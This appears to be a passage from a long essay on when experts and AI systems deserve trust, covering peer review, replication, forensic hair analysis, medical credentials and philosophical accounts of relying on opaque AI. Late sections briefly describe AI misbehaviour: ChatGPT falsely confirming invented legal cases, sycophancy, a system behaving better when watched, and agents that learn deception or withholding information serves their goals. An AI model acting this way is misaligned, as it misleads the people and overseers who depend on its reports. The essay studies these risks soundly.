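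Journals can't easily fix this by training referees or choosing them better. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes a study in which no type of training or experience predicted who would review well. Referees may miss errors partly because they usually see only a description of the work. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have the data or the computer code, and would not have time to go through them anyway.

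### The same paper before two committees

Another way to test referees is to have two groups judge the same paper independently. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has done this twice. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as chairs in 2014, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment from 2021. Both times, the chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent them to two committees.

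| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about half | 50.6% |

If two committees each accepted a share p of papers by separate lotteries, they would disagree on about 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 0.227, so lotteries would have produced disagreement on about 35% of papers. The actual committees disagreed about a third less often than that, but a paper accepted by one still had only an even chance of being accepted by the other.

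Most of the disagreement seems to have been about merit rather than mistakes. Some decisions carried a note that they could have gone the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement, the rate of inconsistent decisions fell from 23% to 16%. The committees agreed least about the best work. One put forward 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Some of the split decisions did involve outright errors. One committee had accepted four papers that the conference finally rejected for what it considered a fatal flaw, and in two more cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

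Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They treated each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share (shared quality contributed 1.28 and individual opinion 1.27, in the units of their model).

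Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how the papers had fared. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between referees' scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. Some of that contrast would appear anyway, because accepted papers all scored fairly well and their scores therefore varied little. Citations are also a rough measure of a paper's worth. Cortes and Lawrence warn, too, against treating agreement between committees as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

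### How many published findings hold up

Even a perfect referee could not tell from a manuscript that its result came from a lucky sample. Finding that out requires replication, which means running the study again with new evidence. The largest recent effort was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the results for 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

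The teams used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review their plans beforehand. Their studies were typically large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one. They found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 49.3% of the papers, a significant result with an opposing pattern for 9.7%, and no clear effect for most of the rest. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

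These results don't show that half of the papers are wrong. A replication can fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters, and the teams tried to repeat only positive results, some of which were bound to shrink. They also applied 13 tests of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. But the main figure is in line with earlier projects. The New York Times (2026) reports that the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues matched the original results of only 39% of 100 psychology papers, and that fewer than half of the results held up when he and a group of cancer biologists repeated 50 experiments. A layperson who knows only that a social science finding appeared in a respected journal should therefore not be very confident in it.

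### How long it took to catch Stapel

Fraud by an expert can go undetected for years, although Hardwig thought experts need not worry much about bad faith in their peers because it would come out. The Dutch psychologist Stapel invented data from 2004 or earlier until he was stopped in 2011, according to *Flawed Science* (2012), the joint report of committees set up by the three universities where he had worked. In that time his papers got past co-authors, referees and the editors of leading journals. The committees found it hard to understand how none of these people had noticed that some of the experiments he described would have been almost impossible to carry out.

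Three young researchers in Stapel's own department exposed him. He often told students that he would collect the data himself, and then handed them finished results to analyse. The three grew suspicious, gathered evidence for months, and took it to the head of the department. Others, including senior colleagues, had had doubts earlier but had not pursued them.

So peers did discover the fraud, as Hardwig said they would, but they worked close to Stapel and saw data that his referees never saw. They also took a considerable risk in accusing a powerful man. A single case can't show how often peers catch fraud, and the known cases are a poor guide because they leave out undetected fraud.

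### Do better credentials mean better results?

Medicine offers the best evidence on credentials, because researchers can link doctors' exam scores to their patients' outcomes. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (2024), Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues did this for 6,898 newly trained American hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards. The data covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older people.

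The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between their patients. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within a week than patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of all patients died within a week, so this amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per thousand stays. At 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%.

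Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that trainees receive at the end of residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. These ratings did not predict any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than those of low-rated ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It is surprising that the ratings were not predictive, because they came from senior doctors who had watched the trainees at work, and scores on a written exam did help predict patients' survival. Perhaps supervisors are reluctant to give low marks, or rate qualities that do not affect death rates.

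Results are similar for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which state medical boards use in deciding whom to license. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covered 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Specialist board certification made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for scores and other factors. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of doctors trained in the United States.

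Older studies of certification have mixed results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 101,251 heart attack patients in which certified doctors followed recommended care more often, but their patients were just as likely to die. In two other studies it describes, certified doctors' patients had fewer deaths from heart attacks. Two research teams also have a conflict of interest of the kind Goldman warned about. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the certification examination, and Abulela and colleagues did their study within the organisation that controls the licensing scores. Both teams still published results unfavourable to credentials.

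All of these studies compare doctors who have already qualified, so they provide little evidence on whether licences serve their main purpose, which is to keep out people with no training. Das and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing this in India, where they sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to public doctors and to private practitioners without medical qualifications. The two groups did about equally well, because the private practitioners made up for their lack of training by putting more effort into each patient. But the standard of care was low, and 70% of all the practitioners provided some unnecessary treatment.

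### Services that nobody can judge afterwards

A patient who receives unnecessary treatment may never find out. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot tell what they need and often cannot tell afterwards whether they got it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Levy's brake pads, which the mechanic may or may not have needed to replace, are a credence good.

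In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) measured how often dentists recommend treatment a patient doesn't need, whether deliberately or by mistake. They sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in Switzerland, each time with the same x-ray. He had a patch of decay that had not gone past the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended filling it anyway. They proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of about $550, and together named at least 13 different teeth.

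The patient couldn't tell a dentist who had misread the x-ray from one who wanted the money. The dentists recommended filling a variety of teeth, which suggests a good deal of honest error. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with few appointments booked were more likely to recommend treatment. For each extra day the patient had to wait for an appointment, the chance that the dentist would recommend an unnecessary filling fell by more than a percentage point. Dentists who displayed their prices, as the law requires, recommended fewer fillings than the 60% who didn't. On some visits the patient mentioned that he had sent his x-ray to an online service for another opinion, but this made no significant difference to the recommendations.

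The 28% applies to one man with one minor problem and shouldn't be taken as a rate for dentistry in general. It does allow a rough estimate of how much further opinions help. If a patient like this one asked three dentists at random and followed the majority, he would get an unnecessary filling about 19% of the time. That is a modest improvement for three consultations, and it depends on most dentists being right.

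### When a whole profession is wrong

Asking other experts cannot catch a mistake that the whole profession makes. For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. They could say whether two hairs looked alike, but nobody knew how many other people had hair that looked the same. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, explain that the most an examiner could properly say was that a suspect might be the source.

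But in court, some examiners implied that a hair could only have come from the defendant, some gave odds that had no basis, and some cited the thousands of hairs they had examined without mistaking one person's for another's. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review it had carried out with the Justice Department and two organisations that work for defendants. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials in which their testimony counted against the defendant. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in court or in their written reports. Defendants in at least 35 of these trials received the death penalty, and the review found errors in 33 of those. By 2018 the review had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

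In the review, an erroneous statement was one that went beyond what the science could support, so these figures do not measure how often the hair came from someone else. Cole and colleagues also found errors in half of 1,729 laboratory reports, a lower rate than in testimony. They think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial, although testimony is also longer than a report and offers more chances for error. Hair evidence contributed to the convictions of at least 129 people who were later cleared, even though in most of these cases the examiner had kept within the permitted limits, for example by calling two hairs "consistent".

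The examiners looked trustworthy by every measure that Goldman and Anderson recommend. They had official positions, long experience and the agreement of their colleagues. But that agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because they had learned from one another, and the FBI's two-week courses taught some of the same flawed language to several hundred state and local examiners.

Some of the hair examiners' peers saw the problem. A leading hair researcher wrote as early as 1976 that examiners should not name a particular person as the source of a hair. At a symposium that the FBI hosted in 1985, the forensic scientist Peter De Forest complained that colleagues wrote cautious reports and then told juries that they had never seen two people's hairs match. Yet the practice went on for years. According to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an account by the national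 association of defence lawyers (NACDL), a critical report from the National Academy of Sciences and the exoneration of three men between 2009 and 2012 finally forced the FBI to act. In all three cases, DNA tests had contradicted the hair examiners. One of the men, Kirk Odom, was convicted of a 1981 rape. About thirty years later, a DNA test showed that the hair on the victim's nightgown was not his.

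### Regular surroundings and honest feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives a useful way to sort these cases. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, wrote it with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They had expected to disagree about experts, but they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the signs the expert sees are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

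Kahneman and Klein counted poker as regular even though its outcomes are uncertain, since a good player learns which bets pay off over time. They thought nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters cannot. They also noted that one person may be an expert in some parts of a job and not in others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing fraud. The same may have been true of Stapel's referees, who knew his theories well but had little practice in spotting invented data.

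Their conditions concern quick judgments, whereas a referee can work slowly and apply textbook rules. But slow judgment also has to be learned, and referees rarely hear about the errors they missed. In the BMJ experiment, they did best at catching biased randomisation, a standard flaw that looks much the same from one trial to the next. Predicting which good papers will succeed may fail the first condition as well, if what makes a paper influential is too irregular for anyone to learn.

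Hospital doctors get better feedback, because their patients recover or die within days. Even so, no doctor could notice a difference of three deaths per thousand from experience alone. A dentist who fills a tooth never finds out whether it would have been fine without the filling. Hair examiners were probably worse off still, because their feedback was misleading. A conviction must have seemed to confirm their testimony, even though the testimony had helped to cause it. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of a doctor who was proud of predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true.

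Several of the safeguards worked mainly because an outcome became visible. DNA testing showed that hair examiners had helped to convict innocent men, after criticism from the examiners' colleagues had failed to convince the FBI. Replication showed which published findings could be repeated. Medical examination scores deserve more trust than supervisors' ratings because researchers compared both with patients' deaths. Before that, the ratings might well have seemed the better guide.

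If human referees miss most of the errors in a paper, then having no human referees for a superhuman system is a smaller loss than it first appears. But in that case, much of the confidence people rightly place in experts comes from results they can eventually see, and that confidence carries over only to AI systems whose results they can also see.

Other safeguards worked before there was any outcome to check. Some BMJ reviewers caught the biased randomisation, one NeurIPS committee sometimes stopped a flawed paper that the other had let through, and Stapel's junior colleagues saw that his data could not be real. In each case the people who caught the problem understood the field well enough to recognise it, and Stapel's colleagues also had access to the data. With a superhuman system, people might have full access and still not understand the work well enough to recognise a problem.

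## Can an AI system be trusted as a person is, or only relied on?

When Stapel's fraud came out, he lost his job, and the co-authors he had deceived had reason to feel betrayed. An AI system that wrongly reports a tumour has no job to lose. In Baier's terms, it can disappoint the doctor who relied on it but cannot betray her. This difference might not matter to a patient if the advice is usually right, but the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks it matters a great deal in science, because the usual explanation of why scientists may believe one another concerns people who can answer for their work. Her argument is a good starting point because supporters of each main alternative reject a different step of it.

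### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, begins with a view that many philosophers of science accept and that she finds convincing herself. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This opaque dependence is acceptable because scientists trust those colleagues, who can answer for what they do, and because scientific institutions keep that trust within bounds.
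3. Scientists now depend in the same way on AI systems, which cannot answer for anything, and no person understands these systems well enough to take full responsibility for them.
4. The accepted view therefore does not explain why it is reasonable to believe results that rest on such systems.

The first step is Hardwig's, and the physics paper with 99 authors illustrates it. The second needs more defence, because reliance might seem enough. Koskinen replies that a scientist who cannot check a colleague's work has to count on the colleague not to fake it, botch it or steal ideas, and these are moral expectations. Following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, she adds that research involves value judgments which colleagues inherit without seeing. For example, a toxicologist who decides how much evidence to require before calling a chemical safe weighs the risk of false alarms against the risk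 of poisonings. Anyone who uses the verdict has to trust that the toxicologist struck an acceptable balance.

This trust is supposed to be backed by checks. Scientists train one another, review one another's papers and keep records so that others can check the work later. But these checks also depend on people being honest and careful, because referees can miss errors and records can be falsified. The BMJ experiment, in which reviewers missed most of the planted errors, strengthens this part of her argument. If formal checks catch so little, science must owe much of its reliability to people who are honest and careful when nobody is checking.

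### Why ordinary instruments escape the problem

Scientists have always used instruments they don't understand. A biologist may have no idea how the electronics in her microscope work, and nobody thinks her results are worse for it. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, this is fine as long as someone understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. On this view, depending on an instrument means indirectly depending on people. The biologist trusts the people who designed her microscope, just as people who drive over a bridge trust its engineers and builders.

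Koskinen thinks AI breaks this chain because of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essential epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which go through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. Koskinen applies the idea to systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers, because their developers cannot fully trace how the systems reach their results.

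Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small round patch of psychedelic colours that anyone could print. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the photograph a toaster, whatever else was in it. The researchers thought this happened because classifiers learn to pick out the most striking object in a scene, but Koskinen says the reason is still not entirely clear. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might not notice a subtler mistake, and could not turn to anyone who knew exactly how the classifier worked.

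Koskinen's problem arises when scientists use an AI system's output itself as evidence. She agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it by other means. If an AI system proposes a new antibiotic and laboratory tests show that it kills the bacteria, the evidence comes from the tests.

### Belief without transparency

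The most developed alternative holds that a reliable process is enough. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, but argue that nobody needs to follow every step. They note that doing so is logically possible, but that people's limited time, memory and attention prevent it.

Durán and Formanek build on process reliabilism, a theory Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. In their version, computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process.

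Goldman's theory does not require believers to have any reason for thinking that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this of scientists, and they identify four places to look for reasons:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis builds several different models of the same thing and looks for results that they all share.
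- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have done before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though they consider it rather weak on its own, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Each of these must also be reliable. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if the program meant to place the first residents at random does not do so. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

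Koskinen grants that reliabilist accounts describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that they leave out trust and responsibility. This will not move someone who thinks only reliability matters. The value judgments involved in these systems give her a better objection. Training can leave a classifier more likely to miss cancer in some groups of patients than in others, and high overall accuracy does not show that this difference is acceptable. Still, a reliabilist could test for such differences too, and adjust the system or restrict its use.

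Computational reliabilism was developed for simulations and may not apply as well to systems that learn. A weather simulation implements equations that physicists wrote down beforehand, so programmers can verify it against them. A neural network that reads scans has no such equations. Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms, but a learned system has to be judged much more by comparing its answers with answers that people already have. This works well for common cancers, where a biopsy can show whether the system was right, but less well for questions that only the system can answer. There are also statistical limits on what a good record can show.

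### Who answers for the machine?

Uwe Peters disputes the third step of Koskinen's argument, that nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he suggests that requiring full transparency before believing an AI system's output may be unusually demanding. People do not know everything that goes on in a colleague's head either, and he thinks scientists deserve trust because they follow the norms of their field. He argues that developers can be responsible for a system's processing even when it is opaque to them. He has also warned that requiring full transparency could absolve them of responsibility for their own products.

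This seems right about blame. A dog's owner has to pay for a bite without understanding the dog's brain, and *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who hand part of their work to an AI enhancement are just as responsible for mistakes in the result. The prospect of blame also gives developers a reason to test their systems, which is some evidence that the systems work. But Koskinen was asking for informed responsibility. A hospital director answers for surgeons whose operations she can't evaluate, and patients can accept this because other surgeons at the hospital can evaluate them. If nobody can evaluate the work, someone's willingness to take the blame is much weaker evidence that the work is good.

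Koskinen also answers the comparison with human minds, arguing that scientists judge a claim by a public justification that is separate from the thinking that produced it. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the experiment. An opaque system's output may come with no separate justification, in which case justifying it depends on the hidden process. Peters replies that explainable AI, a set of methods for working out what influenced a system's answer, can supply public reasons. Koskinen doubts that such explanations are enough, because nobody can guarantee that an explanation built afterwards matches what the system did. An explanation could still help if it pointed to something people can check for themselves, such as a shadow on a scan that a radiologist had missed.

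Another proposal is to treat the human and the machine together as the expert. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts on their own, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they lack. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own way of working, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, people should ask whether to trust the radiologist and classifier together, not the classifier alone.

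How well this works depends on what the human must be able to do. Koskinen compares two views of people who extend their minds with tools. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that the person must be able to respond if something goes wrong, and she thinks a scientist with an opaque classifier often cannot. Andy Clark thinks people don't need to monitor the tool, because they don't monitor their own memories either. But he also holds that a tool becomes part of someone's mind only if they accept its output more or less automatically, which careful scientists don't do with AI systems. The hybrid is most convincing where the human could do a fair part of the job alone. For example, a radiologist can re-examine a scan that the classifier has flagged. If the system surpasses every radiologist, the human can still take responsibility for how people use the answer, but contributes little to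 its accuracy.

### Should a doctor set her own judgment aside?

People have to decide how much weight to give a machine's answers, whether or not it can be an expert. In philosophy, an epistemic authority for a person is someone who is much better placed to know about a subject and can help that person with it. The usual definitions assume that an authority has beliefs and communicates through testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes Rico Hauswald's proposal to revise the concept so that AI systems can count as authorities alongside humans. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) also holds that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and suggests that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. But Ferrario and colleagues allow AI systems only weak authority, and only in certain contexts, according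 to *New Publication*, a summary of their paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two rules for using the answers of a system that does qualify. Under preemption, which Linda Zagzebski defended for human authorities, the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, the answer is one more reason to weigh with the others.

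The rules lead to different results in an invented case where a doctor is examining patients with a spot on the lung, half of whom have cancer. An AI system classifies 95% of the scans correctly and the doctor classifies 80% correctly, and each is as good at recognising cancer as at ruling it out. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 23 patients in every hundred, and the system will be right in 19 of those cases. A doctor who always follows the system will diagnose 95 patients in every hundred correctly, but if she sticks to her own opinion in a random half of the disagreements, she will diagnose only 87 or 88 correctly. The main argument for preemption is that a person who tries to improve on a better judge will usually make things worse.

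Suppose the system classifies a patient's scan as cancer. It is 19 times as likely to give this result if the patient has cancer as if not, so even odds of cancer become 19:1, or 95%. The doctor looks at the same scan and thinks the spot is harmless. She is four times as likely to think this if the spot is harmless as if it is cancer, which reduces the odds to 19:4, or 83%. She then finds a scan from another hospital, which the system never received, showing that the spot was there five years ago and has not grown. If such a history is 50 times as likely with a harmless spot as with cancer, the odds fall to 19:50, or 28%, even if she ignores her own reading of the new scan.

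| What the doctor has besides the system's answer | Chance of cancer under preemption | Chance of cancer if she weighs everything | What Lange's rule tells her to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% | Defer |
| Her own reading of the same scan | 95% | 83% | Defer |
| An old scan that the system never received | 95% | 28% | Withhold deference |

When the doctor has only her own reading, both rules favour the diagnosis of cancer, though with different confidence. The 83% also assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system has already picked up everything she can see in the scan, her opinion adds nothing and 95% is the right figure. The old scan, however, is new evidence, and a strict preemptionist who ignored it could send a healthy patient to surgery. A more sensible preemptionist would give the old scan to the system and ask again, which Lange also recommends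 as an option, but somebody first has to realise that the old scan matters.

Lange's own rule involves less weighing than its name suggests. Under it, users should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The doctor is much less reliable than the system, so her own reading of the scan meets none of these conditions, and she defers just as a preemptionist would. That seems sensible. In practice the rule is preemption with exceptions, and nearly all the disagreement between the two views is about those exceptions.

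Lange worries that users will overlook the cases in which they should not defer to an AI system. A system with an impressive record may seem infallible, so a doctor may assume it has already considered whatever she knows. It also gives fewer signs of trouble than a human colleague, who might hesitate or contradict himself. Lange thinks his rule would help doctors keep their skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. This is less certain, since a doctor who defers in nearly every case gets little practice at diagnosis and may slowly lose the ability to recognise exceptions.

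People would find some of the exceptions hard to use with a superhuman system. Only another AI system could be comparably reliable, and people might not recognise a repeated error if they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The case of the old scan is encouraging because the doctor could correct the system without having more medical knowledge than it had. She had information about the patient that the system lacked.

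### Conditions for believing what an AI system says

Chatbots are a harder case because their answers sound like testimony. On most philosophical definitions, testifying requires an intention to communicate, and present AI systems probably have no intentions. Bell thinks it is a mistake to spend much effort redefining testimony. He proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, in the way a scientist uses a model, and then checking whether the similarities that matter for a given question hold. The comparison can mislead when AI systems differ from human witnesses in a way that matters. For example, language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a user has to ask whether a differently worded question would have got the same answer.

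*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out three conditions that a system must meet, in addition to being accurate, before a user has good grounds for relying on its output. Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another.

Epistemic humility means that the system communicates the limits of its competence, and keeps doing so when the user presses it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Users also have to understand the warnings. In its early deployment, a research assistant called AVA-AI had only about 50 reports to draw on and declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. When it had over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10%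 of the time, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

Epistemic access means that users can inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. Citations do not guarantee this. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools that link their answers to sources, and found that the tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim, which a lawyer could discover only by reading the case.

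The last condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, means the system does not discount what people know or need because of who they are. In the IatroBench benchmark, five models gave more complete guidance to someone who seemed to be a doctor than to a patient asking about the same clinical facts. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while the patient was told only to see a professional.

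These conditions are reasonable for a chatbot in a law firm, but they look too strict as conditions on all justified reliance. If access were always necessary, most dependence on human experts would be unjustified too. Karnatak and colleagues take the idea of access partly from the philosopher Edward Craig, who asked only that a good informant show some detectable sign of being worth relying on. A superhuman system could meet that weaker standard, provided the sign was good evidence and people had some way of knowing it was.

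Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the superhuman case in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They want AI systems to show competence, to be falsifiable and to behave as an intellectually honest person would. A falsifiable system, in their sense, gives a faithful account of its evidence and reasoning and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They acknowledge that the reasoning current models display falls short of this.

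They also consider what should happen if AI systems come to know more than humans in critical areas. Evaluators would then have to judge answers less by their accuracy and more by whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability matters most, because Stapel's invented results were also plausible and largely consistent. A testable claim commits the system to something people may be able to observe.

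### If AI systems became responsible agents

Most of these writers assume that present AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, or at least make arguments that don't require them to have any. Bell notes that some philosophers already disagree, and says that if AI systems turned out to have mental states, people could treat them as testifiers in the ordinary sense. Some of these writers' arguments would then hold up better than others.

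The hybrid view would change most. Ferrario and colleagues deny expertise to AI because it lacks understanding, so a system that understood medicine could be an expert without a human partner. Peters's view would change less, because developers could still be responsible for a system that was also responsible for itself, as a hospital answers for its staff, though the developers might be tempted to blame the system.

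If an AI system were a responsible agent, Koskinen's third step would need rewriting, because scientists would depend on something that could in principle deserve trust. That alone would not make trusting it reasonable, since Stapel was a responsible agent and still fabricated data. Scientists' trust in one another also rests on training, on the threat of disgrace and on colleagues who can investigate suspicious work. To trust an AI system in this way, people would need to know what it valued, what it stood to lose and who could detect its misconduct. Koskinen's demand for public justification would not change, because scientists already make it of one another.

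If AI systems were agents, the evidence that computational reliabilism depends on would be harder to interpret, even though the theory doesn't mention agents. Engineers can treat a bridge's behaviour under test as a guide to its behaviour in use, because a bridge does not hold up better on the day of the inspection, but a person who knows that an examiner is watching may behave better than usual. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser built up a good record and then misled students, following the researchers' instructions. An AI system with its own aims might do something similar without being instructed to.

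The same goes for deference. Lange's definition of an authority, which he takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, requires it to be prepared to help the person who consults it. This requirement is hardly more than a formality for a lung-scan classifier, but it would be the main thing to establish about a system that could choose what to report, and the system's superior knowledge would not be evidence that it was prepared to help.

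This difficulty could arise well before anyone agrees that AI systems are responsible agents. Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, as a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shapes the information others rely on. They warn that such systems, when working among other AI agents, might learn that deceiving others or withholding information is the best way to reach a goal. A system like that could mislead people as systematically as a dishonest expert, even if it had no intentions in the philosopher's sense and nobody could sensibly blame it. People who relied on it as they rely on a bridge would check for wear and accidental faults, but they would also need to check for deception.

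## How far does measured accuracy justify trust in answers nobody can check?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Patients accept such drugs because trials or long experience show that people who take them do better. Perhaps people could accept an AI system's answers on the same basis, by measuring how often it is right without asking how it reaches them. Computational reliabilism, which grounds belief in the reliability of a process, defends this approach in general terms, but much of the practical argument has been about medicine.

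### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The aspirin and lithium examples come from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 against a blanket requirement that medical AI be explainable. Supporters of the requirement reasoned that doctors expect the experts they consult to justify their advice, so a machine should be able to justify its advice too. London thought this standard suited structural engineering, where people understand enough about the causes to explain why a bridge will stand. In medicine, doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, and their theories about why are often wrong.

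He had good evidence that the theories are unreliable. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final phase of trials fail there. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. An expert could have given patients a sensible explanation for either treatment.

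London added that doctors' own judgment is opaque. A doctor weighing a patient's age and other illnesses when deciding whether to prescribe a drug relies on associations she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. An algorithm's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's. London argued that preferring a less accurate system because it is simpler is "a lethal prejudice" if it means more missed diagnoses and patients gain nothing in return.

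London did not think that accuracy at one task qualifies a system for another. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have killed some of them. London proposed allowing a system to make only the decisions on which testers have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. He also wanted trials that measure what happens to patients, and further checks once a system is in use.

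This is a good argument, and it holds even when the system is better than a human expert. But it requires an outcome that people can recognise. Researchers can test aspirin without understanding how it works because patients can tell them whether their headaches have gone.

### Hinton's surgeon

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes a similar challenge that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted on Twitter in February 2020. He asked people to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked.

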